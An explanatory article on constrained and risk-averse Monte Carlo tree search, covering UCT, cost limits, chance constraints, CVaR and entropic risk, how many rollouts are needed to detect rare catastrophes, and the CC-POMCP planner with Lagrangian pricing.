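# Constrained and risk-averse Monte Carlo tree search with a limited number of rollouts

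## What does a tree search planner do, and how is a limit on risk written down?

Monte Carlo tree search chooses actions one at a time when the outcome of each action is uncertain. Before every real action, a program simulates many possible futures from the current situation, records how they turn out, and picks the action whose futures went best on average. The method came out of computer Go. Rémi Coulom proposed it in 2006, as did Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári. Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, credit it with raising Go programs from 14 kyu, the level of an average amateur, to 5 dan, an advanced one. Researchers have since applied it to scheduling, vehicle routing, security patrols and chemical synthesis.

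A plan can have a good average outcome even if one in a thousand of its possible futures ends in disaster. Constrained versions of the method therefore track a second quantity, called the cost, and try to keep it under a limit. Risk-averse versions change the objective so that bad outcomes get more weight than their probability alone would give them. Both can run only as many simulations as fit in the time before the next action, which may be short. Świechowski and colleagues note that general video game playing competitions allow a program 40 milliseconds per move.

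### The decision problem and its simulator

The formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for every step. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for picking actions. The planner looks ahead a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, and usually aims to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

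A very small example will serve throughout. It has one decision and two actions:

- the safe action pays a reward of 1 and never costs anything;
- the risky action pays 2, and with probability p = 0.001 it also triggers a catastrophe of cost 1.

Anyone who knows p can solve this problem on paper, without tree search. Planners for larger problems rarely know the probabilities and usually work from a generative model instead. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) defines this as a randomised procedure that takes a state and an action and returns the reward and one next state, drawn at random with the correct probabilities. A generative model gives less information than a table of those probabilities, but more than a single run of real experience, because the planner can reset it to any state and try again. In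 the example, a table would show the probability 0.001, whereas each call to a generative model returns a cost of 0 or 1, and a handful of calls will usually return only zeros.

The obvious way to plan with such a simulator is to call it the same number of times for every action, in every state reached, down to a fixed depth. Kearns and colleagues proved that this finds a near-optimal action in a running time that does not depend on the number of states. However, the running time grows exponentially with depth. With two actions, ten samples of each and a depth of five, one decision needs about 20⁵, or 3.2 million, simulator calls. Current tree search methods distribute simulations unevenly, largely to avoid making so many calls.

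### How the tree grows

A search tree has the current state at its root, and its branches are actions and the states that followed them in simulation. The planner builds it by repeating one cycle of four phases:

1. Selection. Starting at the root, the planner moves down through the part of the tree already in memory and picks an action at each state by a fixed rule, until it reaches the tree's edge.
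2. Expansion. It adds one new node there, occasionally more.
3. Rollout. From the new node it simulates onward to the end of the problem, often with random actions, and adds up what it collects.
4. Backup. It sends the result back along the path to the root and updates the average and the visit count of every action on the way.

Papers use "rollout" both for the third phase and for the whole pass from the root to the horizon. From here on it means the whole pass, and the budget n is the number of passes the planner may run before it must act. The planner can stop after any number of passes and return the root action with the best average so far.

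Almost everything about how well this works depends on the selection rule. The standard one is UCT, short for upper confidence bounds applied to trees, which Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, took from the theory of slot machines with unknown payouts. In state s, after trying each action once, the planner picks the action a that maximises

Q(s,a) + C √( ln N(s) / N(s,a) )

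Q(s,a) is the average total reward of the rollouts that took action a from s, N(s) is the number of rollouts that have passed through s, N(s,a) is the number that took a there, and C is a constant. When rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the usual first choice is C = √2. The square-root term is an exploration bonus that is large for actions with few visits and shrinks with each new visit, so an action that looks poor after three bad rollouts is still tried again later.

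The bonus also explains why the visit counts are so uneven. Suppose that, in the two-action example, cost is ignored and the rewards are halved, so that the safe action is worth 0.5 and the risky one 1. UCT keeps the sum of estimated value and bonus roughly equal for the two actions. The safe action therefore has about 14 visits after 100 rollouts, about 36 after 1,000 and about 62 after 10,000, and the risky action has the rest. If the search instead penalises cost heavily enough that the safe action looks better, the risky action gets only a few dozen visits. In both cases, the planner has the least data about the action that currently looks worse, including its dangers.

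Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that this pattern is general. If an action's value is g below the best, its average number of visits grows only with the logarithm of n, and the upper bound on that number scales with 1/g². They also proved that every action's count keeps growing. The bound is loose at small budgets. In the example at n = 1,000, the bound for the worse action is about 890 visits, but the rule visits it only about 36 times.

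Their main theorem is that, for a finite horizon, the probability that UCT returns the wrong action at the root falls to zero at a polynomial rate as the number of rollouts grows. This guarantee is asymptotic and does not give a number of rollouts at which the probability becomes small. Their evidence for finite budgets comes from experiments. On random game trees, UCT found the correct move with about as many evaluations as alpha-beta search, the classical method for two-player games, and the number needed grew roughly with the square root of the number of final positions. On a sailing problem, where a boat crosses a grid under shifting wind, UCT reached a given average error with markedly fewer simulator calls than two rival planners on grids of up to 40 × 40 squares. Neither test contains a rare disaster, since moves in the game trees have fixed outcomes and a single step in the sailing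 problem costs between 1 and 8.6.

Sometimes the planner cannot see the state, only observations that depend on it, such as a sensor reading or the cards on the table. The model is then a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The planner works from a belief, which is the probability distribution over states given all actions and observations so far. In small problems it can update the belief exactly with Bayes' theorem. In *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, Silver and Veness introduced POMCP, a planner that avoids the exact update by representing the belief as a collection of sample states. It begins each rollout from one of these samples, drawn at random. After a real action, it runs the simulator from such samples and keeps the resulting states whose simulated observation matches the real one. The nodes of its tree are histories of actions and observations, not states. Silver and Veness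 ran POMCP on a version of the game Battleship with about 10¹⁸ states and a partially observable Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶, and they report hundreds of thousands of rollouts per second. Planners with slower simulators get far fewer. The risk limits that follow also apply to POMDPs, with histories or beliefs in place of states.

### A limit on expected cost

The most common way to state a limit is the constrained MDP. Every step now yields a cost as well as a reward, and the problem becomes

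maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ Δ

where Δ is the cost threshold. A policy is feasible if its true expected cost is at most Δ. The idea is old: according to Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, additional constraints were already among the main topics of Cyrus Derman's 1970 book on Markov decision processes. The usual reference today is Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* of 1999. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the problem as one controller that minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on others, with delays, losses and throughput in engineering systems as examples.

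In the running example with Δ = 0.0005, the safe action is feasible and has a reward of 1. The risky action has an expected cost of 0.001, twice the threshold, so a planner that must pick a single action has to pick the safe one. If the planner can randomize and picks the risky action with probability x, its expected reward is 1 + x and its expected cost is 0.001x. The constraint limits x to at most 0.5, so the best policy has an expected reward of 1.5.

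An MDP without constraints always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, as the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains, whereas the constrained problem allows policies that depend on the past and randomise. *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) builds the coin toss into its planner. It takes the two options whose expected costs, c_l and c_h, are closest to Δ from below and above, and plays the one with the higher expected cost with probability (Δ − c_l)/(c_h − c_l). In the example, that is (0.0005 − 0)/(0.001 − 0), again one half.

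The constraint applies to the policy before the coin toss, when the expected cost is 0.0005. Once the coin has selected the risky action, the expected cost is 0.001. Over 2,000 such decisions, the policy takes the risky action about 1,000 times and causes one catastrophe on average, which matches the rate of 0.0005 per decision. If the limit must hold for each action actually taken, the planner has to give up the extra half unit of reward.

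### A limit on the probability of failure

A chance constraint caps the probability that a failure happens at any time up to the horizon:

P(failure at some step) ≤ Δ

Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Gifford Symonds introduced constraints of this kind to optimisation in the late 1950s. Charnes and Cooper (1959) presented them in *Chance-Constrained Programming* as a tool for planning over time under uncertainty and worked through an industrial example.

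In the one-step example, a chance constraint and an expected-cost constraint are equivalent because the cost is 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 otherwise. Both allow the risky action half the time. They differ when failures can repeat. Suppose an agent plays the risky action at each of 1,000 steps and carries on after each catastrophe. Its expected cost is 1, while the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 0.63. Over ten steps the two numbers are nearly equal, at 0.01 and 0.00996. As Kurečka and colleagues point out, a planner for constrained MDPs can also handle chance constraints if the state records enough history. Here one extra bit that records whether a failure has occurred is enough, with a cost charged only when that bit first changes.

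### A limit on the worst outcomes

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) measures how bad the bad cases are, which neither of those constraints does. It is the average cost over the worst share τ of outcomes, and a planner can require it to stay below Δ or minimise it directly. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev introduced the name and the standard formula in finance in 2000.

For the risky action, a thousandth of outcomes are catastrophes and the rest have zero cost. At τ = 0.1, the worst tenth of outcomes includes all the catastrophes, which make up one in a hundred of that tenth, so the CVaR is 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. At τ = 0.001, the worst thousandth of outcomes consists only of catastrophes, and the CVaR is 1. At τ = 1, the CVaR is the expected cost, 0.001.

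*Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) gives two definitions of the average cost over the worst share τ of outcomes. The first averages all costs at or above a quantile, which is the level that a given share of outcomes stays at or below. The second averages the quantiles themselves across the worst share of outcomes. The two agree when costs vary continuously, but they can differ when disasters are rare and all of one size, as with the risky action here. The 90% quantile of its cost is 0 and no outcome costs less than 0, so at τ = 0.1 the first definition averages over every outcome and returns the ordinary mean, 0.001. It also returns 0.001 at τ = 0.001. The second gives the correct values, 0.01 at τ = 0.1 and 1 at τ = 0.001, so it is the one to use for costs of this kind.

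Some papers write α for the tail share and others for the confidence level, so the worst 5% of cases may be labelled α = 0.05 or α = 0.95. In the symbols used here, the confidence level is 1 − τ. Zhang and colleagues use α for the confidence level, but they describe a smaller α as more conservative in their introduction and a larger α as more risk-averse after their first theorem. Only the later statement fits their formulas. The bad tail is at the high end for costs and at the low end for rewards.

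For a cost that is either 0 or 1, the CVaR is the failure probability divided by τ, as long as failures are rarer than τ. A limit Δ below 1 on CVaR is therefore the same as a limit of τΔ on the probability of failure. Requiring the CVaR at τ = 0.1 to stay at or below 0.005 again leads to playing the risky action half the time. CVaR is more useful when catastrophes differ in size or when many small costs can add up.

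### Aversion without a limit

The entropic risk measure, or ERM, replaces the average with

ERM = (1/β) ln E[exp(β × cost)]

*Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) traces the entropic risk measure (ERM) to a 1972 paper by Ronald Howard and James Matheson. The exponential inflates large costs before they are averaged, and the logarithm returns the result to the original units. As β approaches 0, the ERM approaches the expected cost, and as β grows, it moves toward the worst case. For the risky action, it is about 0.0017 at β = 1, 0.028 at β = 5 and 0.31 at β = 10. Once β is well above 7, the ERM is close to 1 − 6.9/β, where 6.9 is the logarithm of 1,000, the number of plays per catastrophe. The β needed for a rarer catastrophe grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, so the measure reacts strongly to events that barely affect an average.

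Planners normally use the ERM as the objective, without Δ. Rewards enter as negative costs, so someone has to decide how much reward a catastrophe takes away. If it takes away 10 units, the risky action is worth 1.99 on average against 1 for the safe one, and an ordinary planner takes it. A planner that minimises the ERM switches to the safe action once β passes about 0.69. If the catastrophe took away only 1 unit, no value of β would make the planner switch, because the risky action would yield at least as much as the safe one even when the catastrophe happened. The coin toss is also no longer needed, since Santos and colleagues cite the result that some deterministic policy, depending only on the current state and step, is always optimal for this objective. That result concerns the ERM of the total cost, and applying a risk measure afresh at every step can be a different problem.

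To see how far the four measures can disagree, compare the risky action with a third one that costs exactly 0.001 every time:

| Measure | Certain cost of 0.001 | Risky action |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Probability of a catastrophe | 0 | 0.001 |
| CVaR, τ = 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| CVaR, τ = 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| ERM, β = 1 | 0.001 | 0.0017 |
| ERM, β = 10 | 0.001 | 0.31 |

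A limit on expected cost cannot distinguish the steady small cost in the left-hand column from the rare large one in the right-hand column. It still gives some protection against unlikely, high-impact losses, since it halved the use of the risky action above, so Zhang and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that it gives none. The other measures do distinguish the two columns, but every value in the right-hand column depends on knowing that p is 0.001, which a planner with only a generative model has to estimate from its rollouts.

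## How many rollouts pass before a rare catastrophe is seen?

A planner that has to estimate p from rollouts learns nothing about a catastrophe until one happens in simulation. Suppose n rollouts take the risky action of the running example. Each avoids the catastrophe with probability 1 − p, independently of the rest, so the probability that all of them avoid it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 0.001, this is 0.90 after 100 visits and 0.37 after 1,000. To see at least one catastrophe with 95% confidence, the planner needs (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means

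n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

That comes to 2,995 visits for p = 0.001 and 29,956 for p = 0.0001. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so about 3/p visits are needed.

By the same arithmetic, n visits without a catastrophe rule out, with 95% confidence, only values of p above about 3/n. After 1,000 such visits, p could still be 0.003, which is three times its true value in the example and six times the threshold Δ = 0.0005.

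*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) simulated encounters between pairs of aircraft, giving the same computing time to plain random simulation and to a tree search that steers toward failures. The tree search found more near mid-air collisions as the time limit rose. Plain simulation found none at any limit, so its estimate of the collision risk would have been zero.

### A lower bound for every planner

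A better planning algorithm cannot shorten the wait if it can only use the simulator. To see why, compare two worlds with the same rewards. The risky action triggers the catastrophe with probability 0.001 in the dangerous world and never does in the harmless one. If Δ = 0.0005 and the planner must pick a single action, it should pick the safe action in the dangerous world and the risky action in the harmless one.

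Until a catastrophe occurs, the simulator returns the same results in both worlds, so any planner behaves the same way in both. Suppose the planner uses the risky action in at most n simulator calls and correctly picks it in the harmless world with probability 0.95. In the dangerous world, all these calls come back clean with probability at least 0.999ⁿ. The planner has then seen exactly what it would have seen in the harmless world, and it again picks the risky action with probability 0.95. Its probability of picking the wrong action in the dangerous world is therefore at least

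0.95 × 0.999ⁿ

At n = 1,000 this is 0.35, and it falls to 0.05 only at n = 2,943. At a smaller n, a planner can avoid the error only by also refusing the risky action more often in the harmless world, which loses reward.

Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, use a symmetrical version of this argument. Their objective applies CVaR afresh at every step. When the tail share τ is no larger than the smallest non-zero transition probability, p_min, the objective depends only on the worst outcome that can happen. In their construction, one of two actions can lead to a bad state and the planner does not know which. One sighting settles the matter, and without one the planner has to guess. After N samples of each action, it is right with probability

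1 − ½(1 − p_min)ᴺ

To be right 95% of the time at p_min = 0.001, it needs 2,302 samples of each action. (The transition formula in their proof gives the bad state probability 1 − p_min, but the calculation requires p_min, and the argument works with that correction.)

Deng and colleagues also prove that, up to logarithmic factors, S × A / p_min samples are necessary and sufficient for a problem with S states and A actions. With 1,000 states, four actions and p_min = 0.001, that is about 4 million samples. This count is for the whole problem, but a tree search only has to choose well from its current state and can ignore states it will never reach.

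Choosing each simulator call based on earlier results does not avoid the bound. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) covers algorithms that do this, and its proof compares a baseline model with many alternatives, each of which changes the probabilities for one state-action pair. An algorithm can reliably recognise an alternative only if the expected number of calls to the changed pair, times the average evidence per call, exceeds a constant. The proof measures evidence by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows as two probability distributions become easier to tell apart. For a hazard of probability p against no hazard, the divergence is −ln(1 − p), or roughly p when p is small, so the number of calls needed again scales with 1/p.

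The proof also sums the calls over state-action pairs. Suppose that one of 100 pairs may have a hazard with p = 0.001, and that an algorithm must identify it with probability at least 3/4. The same steps then show that the algorithm needs at least about 27,000 calls in the baseline model, where there is no hazard. Arguments of this type are older than constrained planning. *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2012) used two nearly identical MDPs and credits Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004) with the method for bandit problems.

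The lower bounds for algorithms with a generative model also apply to algorithms that cannot reset the simulator to a state of their choice and see only whole trajectories from a starting state, as *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) points out. A generative model can produce any such trajectory, so a trajectory-only algorithm that beat the bounds could be run with a generative model and beat them there too.

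The bound no longer applies when the planner has other information, such as a table of transition probabilities, a measure of how close each rollout came to disaster, or a justified assumption that similar states carry similar risks. It also does not apply if the simulator allows importance sampling, which makes catastrophes more frequent in simulation and then corrects the estimates for the change.

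### From one sighting to an estimate

A planner that has seen a catastrophe once knows that p is above zero but has only a rough idea of its size. Its natural estimate is the number of catastrophes divided by the number of visits. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the number of samples needed to bring the standard deviation of this estimate below a fraction ε of the true value:

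n > (1 − p) / (p ε²)

To estimate p within 50% of its true value with 95% confidence, 1.96ε must be at most 0.5, so ε can be at most about 0.255. At p = 0.001 this takes about 15,350 visits, in which about 15 catastrophes are expected. Getting within 10% takes about 384,000 visits. Corso and colleagues write that failure probabilities in safety-critical systems can be as low as 10⁻⁹, where a relative error under 10% requires 10¹¹ samples.

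The same obstacle comes up in robotics. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015) plan robot paths under a limit on collision probability in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*. They note that the relative uncertainty of plain simulation is about 1/√(np), so n must be far above 1/p.

In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021), Xu, Huang and colleagues estimated how often a trained agent fails to cross a small grid with a patch of lava. The true failure probability was about 0.004. Plain simulation took 19,306 episodes on average before its estimate settled, compared with 552 for a method based on importance sampling. The formula predicts a relative standard deviation of 11% at 19,306 episodes, which is close to the measured values of 10%, 12% and 13% for three starting positions of the lava.

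To enforce a constraint, the planner only has to know whether the cost is above or below Δ, which does not always require a precise value for p. Telling p = 0.001 from p = 0.0005 with at most a 5% chance of error either way still takes about 30,000 visits, ten times as many as a first sighting. The theory of constrained MDPs has a similar result. If a policy may exceed the limit by a small error ε, the algorithm in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* needs on the order of SAH³/ε² samples, where H is the horizon. If the policy may not exceed the limit at all, the figure rises to SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ is the margin by which the safest policy stays under the limit. This higher figure matches a lower bound from *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022), so the extra samples needed for strict compliance are unavoidable in the worst case.

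### The smallest cost a planner can register

When a catastrophe costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the smallest non-zero average over n visits is 1/n. With Δ = 0.0005, a single catastrophe in fewer than 2,000 visits therefore puts the estimate above the limit. Below 2,000 visits, the comparison with Δ depends only on whether the planner has seen a catastrophe, and any other threshold between 0 and 1/n would give the same result.

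The first of two opposite errors is false safety. Until a rollout hits the catastrophe, the risky action appears to have no cost, although its true cost is twice the limit. Part of this error is deliberate in Threshold UCT, the planner of Kurečka and colleagues. It starts each new leaf with an extra entry of zero cost and zero reward, so that the search does not give up on a branch merely because its first random rollout found no safe path.

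Just after the first catastrophe is seen, the estimate goes from too low to too high. One catastrophe in 100 visits gives an estimate of 0.01, ten times the true cost. Such an overestimate can make a planner reject an action that is within the limit. For example, if an action has p = 0.0001, one fifth of Δ, and its one catastrophe comes within the first 100 visits, the estimate needs 1,900 more visits without a catastrophe to fall to Δ = 0.0005, but UCT gives an action that looks bad only a few dozen visits.

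A planner that can randomise still exceeds the cost limit Δ on average, because the errors do not cancel out. Under the coin-toss rule of Kurečka and colleagues, if the planner's estimate ĉ of the risky action's cost is above Δ, it plays that action with probability Δ/ĉ. With the true cost of 0.001, that probability is one half. After 1,000 visits, the planner has seen no catastrophe 37% of the time, and then it always plays the risky action. Another 37% of the time it has seen exactly one and plays the action with probability one half, and after more sightings it plays the action less often. On average, it plays the risky action 61% of the time, so its true expected cost is 0.00061, 22% over the limit. With 100 visits, it plays the risky action 91% of the time.

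A planner can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other or by taking more samples. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, study this tradeoff for slot machines, some of which are unsafe. Their rule discards every unsafe machine after a finite expected number of rounds, but discarding them faster makes it more likely to discard safe machines too. The rule builds on the sequential probability ratio test, which keeps a running score of how much better one hypothesis explains the data than another.

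Suppose a planner uses the classical form of the test to decide whether an action has p = 0.001 or p = 0.0001, with an error rate of about 5% each way. Each clean visit moves the score slightly toward the lower value, and 3,270 clean visits in a row are enough to accept it. One catastrophe cancels about 2,560 clean visits. Two catastrophes in quick succession are enough to declare the action unsafe, but one is not. A planner that rejects an action after a single early catastrophe is therefore acting on less evidence than a test with 5% errors would require.

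### What the tree does with the visits

So far n has been the number of visits to the risky action, which is smaller than the planner's budget because the search divides its rollouts among the actions at every level of the tree. Suppose each state has four actions, each action always leads to the same next state, and the search divides its rollouts evenly. A budget of 1,000 then gives each root action 250 visits, each action one level down about 62, and each action two levels down about 16. If just one action carries a one-in-a-thousand hazard, the chance of seeing it is 22% if that action is at the root, 6% if it is one level down, and 1.6% if it is two levels down. If actions have random outcomes, the visits are spread even more thinly.

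UCT gives fewer rollouts to actions that look worse. In the scaled example from the previous section, the worse-looking action has about 36 visits after 1,000 rollouts and 62 after 10,000. If it carries a hazard with p = 0.001, the chance that the planner has seen the hazard is 3.5% after 1,000 rollouts and 6% after 10,000. Because the visit count grows with the logarithm of the budget, reaching the 2,995 visits needed for a 95% chance would take more than 10¹⁶⁰ rollouts. This matters most when the planner sees a catastrophe under its preferred action and switches to the alternative, which it has barely tested.

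The concentration of visits can be extreme. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* constructs a binary tree of depth D in which the best path always takes the first action. The number of rollouts UCT needs to find the reward at the end of that path grows like D − 1 nested exponentials. The paper attributes this to UCT's optimism, because its exploration bonus does not give a true upper bound on the value of a barely explored branch. That tree is a worst case, but visits also concentrate in milder problems. In *Bootstrapping Monte Carlo Tree Search with an Imperfect Heuristic* (2012), a UCT variant was guided by a heuristic that was better than random play but far from optimal. On a sailing problem with obstacles, it built trees with up to 20 times fewer nodes than other variants did from the same number of rollouts. A hazard in the missing part of the tree could show up only by chance, in a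 random rollout.

Even when the planner tries every action many times, it tends to choose one whose catastrophes it has not seen. Suppose ten actions each lead to catastrophe with probability p = 0.001 and the planner tries each 1,000 times. Each action shows no catastrophe with probability 0.37, so on average 3.7 of the ten look safe, and the probability that at least one does is 99%. A planner that prefers low estimated cost picks one of these. It estimates the cost at zero, but the true cost is 0.001, the same as for the other actions. For a 95% chance of seeing a catastrophe under every one of the ten actions, it would need about 5,300 visits to each, or 53,000 in total.

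*DESPOT* (2016) describes a POMDP planner that evaluates every policy on the same fixed set of random scenarios. The search may therefore overfit, choosing a policy that does well only on those scenarios. To limit this, the planner weighs a policy's estimated value against its size. This discourages elaborate plans that rest on a few lucky scenarios, but it cannot add a catastrophe that none of the scenarios contains. With 500 scenarios, an event of probability 0.001 is absent from all of them 61% of the time.

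Hazards that recur at every step are easier to notice, but it is still hard to estimate how much the next action adds to the risk. If a rollout takes the risky action at each of 100 steps, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 0.095, and 30 rollouts give a 95% chance of seeing one. If two root actions both lead into this future and one adds 0.001 to the risk at the first step, then after 1,000 visits to each, the standard error of the difference between their estimated risks is 0.013, thirteen times the true difference.

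### Published budgets and repeated decisions

In the main comparison by Kurečka and colleagues, three planners averaged between 268 and 2,634 simulations per decision, depending on the planner and the task. The last two columns of this table are based on the generous assumption that all of these simulations take the hazardous action.

| p | Visits to see it once (95%) | Visits to estimate it within 50% (95%) | Chance of no sighting in 268 visits | Chance of no sighting in 2,634 visits |
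|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 149 | about 750 | 0.004 | practically 0 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | about 15,350 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | about 153,650 | 0.97 | 0.77 |

The top row uses the rarest trap in Kurečka and colleagues' grid mazes. Their other traps had probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, and their non-zero cost thresholds were all at least 0.15, which a planner can resolve with seven visits. The planners therefore mostly had enough simulations to see these traps near the root. These results don't show how the same planners would handle a one-in-a-thousand hazard.

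An agent that takes the risky action at each of 100 decisions has a 9.5% chance of at least one catastrophe, while the limit of 0.0005 per decision allows 4.9%. Suppose the planner runs a new search at each decision, gives the risky action 1,000 visits, and takes it only if none of them ends in catastrophe. It then takes the action at about 37 of the 100 decisions, and the chance of a catastrophe over the run is 3.6%. This is within the limit, although no single estimate was precise enough to check whether the action met the per-decision limit.

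This holds more generally for a planner with only one risky option. A hazard does harm only if it is absent from all n simulations and then occurs in reality. The probability of both is p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is highest when p is about 1/n and never exceeds roughly 0.37/n. But this protection mostly disappears when the planner can choose among many risky actions. With the ten hazardous actions from above, at least one action shows no catastrophe in simulation at 99% of decisions, and the chance of a real catastrophe over 100 decisions is 9.4%, almost as high as without any simulation. UCT's uneven visits also weaken the protection, because n in this formula is the number of visits to the action that the planner finally takes.

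A planner that knows the transition probabilities can account for a rare catastrophe in the expanded part of its tree without having to sample it. Threshold UCT uses the true probabilities where they are available and observed frequencies elsewhere. With a table of these probabilities, the planner can compute the risky action's expected cost of 0.001 without any rollouts. But it must list every possible next state when it expands an action. If it adds next states only when a simulation reaches them, finding the catastrophic one takes as many rollouts as it would without the table. The planner also still relies on sampled rollouts past the last expanded node, so the chance that n rollouts all miss a catastrophe several steps further on is still (1 − p)ⁿ.

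## How does a planner hold expected cost under a limit by putting a price on it?

The simplest way to use cost estimates in a tree search is to forbid every action whose estimated cost is above the limit Δ. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018) tried this as a baseline in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*, choosing at random when every action was over the limit. The baseline acted almost at random in most of their tests, because early rollouts take poor actions, and the resulting high costs push the estimates for every action over the limit. Their own planner, CC-POMCP (cost-constrained POMCP), instead subtracts a price times the expected cost from each plan's expected reward, and adjusts the price during the search until the best plan just meets the limit. It builds on POMCP, Silver and Veness's planner for partially observable problems, and like POMCP it needs only a generative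 model.

### From a limit to a price

The charge per unit of cost is the Lagrange multiplier λ. With λ fixed, the constrained problem becomes an ordinary one, which is to maximise

E[total reward] − λ E[total cost]

In the running example, the safe action is worth 1 at any price and the risky action is worth 2 − 0.001λ. The two tie at λ = 1,000. The planner prefers the risky action below that price and the safe action above it.

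To find the right price, Lee and colleagues start from a linear program. Its unknowns are the expected number of times that the policy takes each action in each belief. It maximises total reward, given that these numbers fit the transition probabilities and that total cost is at most Δ. Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value, and λ is one of the variables in this dual. For the running example with Δ = 0.0005, the dual is to minimise

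V + λΔ, with V ≥ 1, V ≥ 2 − 0.001λ and λ ≥ 0

Here V is the value of the best action at price λ, and λΔ adds back the penalty on the cost that the limit allows. The sum is 2 at λ = 0, falls to 1.5 at λ = 1,000 and returns to 2 at λ = 2,000. The minimum of 1.5 is the reward of the coin-toss policy found earlier.

Lee and colleagues prove that this sum is always a convex curve made of straight pieces, so a planner can find the minimum by going downhill. The downhill direction is the cost of the policy that is best at the current price, minus Δ. If that policy costs too much, λ should go up, and if it leaves part of the limit unused, λ should go down. They also give an upper limit for λ:

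(R_max − R_min) / (ζ(1 − γ))

R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards for one step. The margin ζ is the amount by which some known policy stays under the cost limit Δ. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, gives later rewards and costs less weight. The one-step example has no later steps to discount, so the upper bound on λ is 1/0.0005 = 2,000. Since ζ can't be larger than Δ, a tight cost limit always means that λ has to range over large numbers.

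### One decision of CC-POMCP

Solving the whole problem again for each new price would take far too long. CC-POMCP instead changes the price after every rollout, using whatever estimates it has by then. One decision goes as follows:

1. The planner draws a state from the current belief and runs a rollout. At each history h in the tree, it picks the action a that maximises Q_R(h,a) − λQ_C(h,a) + κ√(ln N(h)/N(h,a)), where Q_R and Q_C are the average reward and cost of the rollouts through that action and κ sets the amount of exploration.
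2. It updates the averages along the path. Because it stores reward and cost separately, a change in λ reprices the whole tree at once, without new rollouts.
3. It finds the root action with the highest Q_R − λQ_C, leaving out the exploration bonus, and sets λ ← λ + α_n(Q_C − Δ). The result must stay between 0 and the upper limit. The step size α_n shrinks as the search goes on.
4. When time runs out, it turns the estimates at the root into probabilities and draws an action.

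The last step is necessary because the best actions tie at the right price, as the two actions do at λ = 1,000, and always picking the same one would either leave part of the limit unused or exceed it. CC-POMCP treats two actions as tied if their priced values differ by less than a tolerance that shrinks as their visit counts grow. It then solves a small linear program for the action probabilities that bring the expected cost as close to Δ as possible. With the example's true costs, the risky action gets a probability of one half.

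After the agent acts, the planner has to work out how much of Δ is left. If it chose action a with probability π(a), the new threshold is

Δ′ = [Δ − π(a) c̄(a) − Σ π(a′) Q_C(a′)] / (γ π(a))

where c̄(a) is the average immediate cost of a, and the sum runs over the other actions. Suppose the coin toss in the example picks the risky action. The new threshold is then zero, since 0.0005 − ½ × 0.001 = 0, and it is also zero if the toss picks the safe action. The planner has spent its allowance by tossing the coin, and whether a catastrophe followed makes no difference. The new threshold is also the same for every observation that can follow a, a weakness that matters when Kurečka and colleagues compare CC-POMCP with their own planner.

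### Tests in which costs are frequent

On a small synthetic problem where every deterministic policy is either infeasible or suboptimal, CC-POMCP converged to the optimal randomised choice, while the baseline converged to the best deterministic one.

The larger tests used Rocksample, where a rover on a grid has to tell good rocks from bad, collect the good ones and leave. Each sensor reading and each badly rewarded step costs 1, and the cost limit Δ is 1. Lee and colleagues compared CC-POMCP with CALP, a solver that uses the full model and had ten minutes to compute a policy in advance. On a 5 × 5 grid with seven rocks, CC-POMCP earned 11.36 at a cost of 0.79, and CALP earned 12.77 at a cost of 0.78. On a 7 × 7 grid with eight rocks, CC-POMCP earned 9.36 at a cost of 0.56, while CALP earned less and exceeded the limit with a cost of 1.20. CALP produced no policy for the two largest problems,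 the larger of which has 7.4 million states, and CC-POMCP kept its cost at 0.09 and 0.69 on them. The baseline's costs ranged from 12.74 to 16.27.

These results took more computing than many planners have available. CC-POMCP needed at least two seconds per decision to match CALP on the smallest grid, and the plots of reward and cost against search effort extend to a million simulations.

Lee and colleagues also ran the planner on the video game Pong, with a cost of 0, 1 or 2 at every step depending on how far the paddle is from the centre:

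| Cost threshold Δ | CC-POMCP's average cost | Average winning margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (no real limit) | 133.00 | 21.00 |
| 100 | 99.88 | 19.27 |
| 50 | 49.95 | 17.88 |
| 30 | 30.40 | −0.07 |
| 20 | 25.36 | −17.80 |

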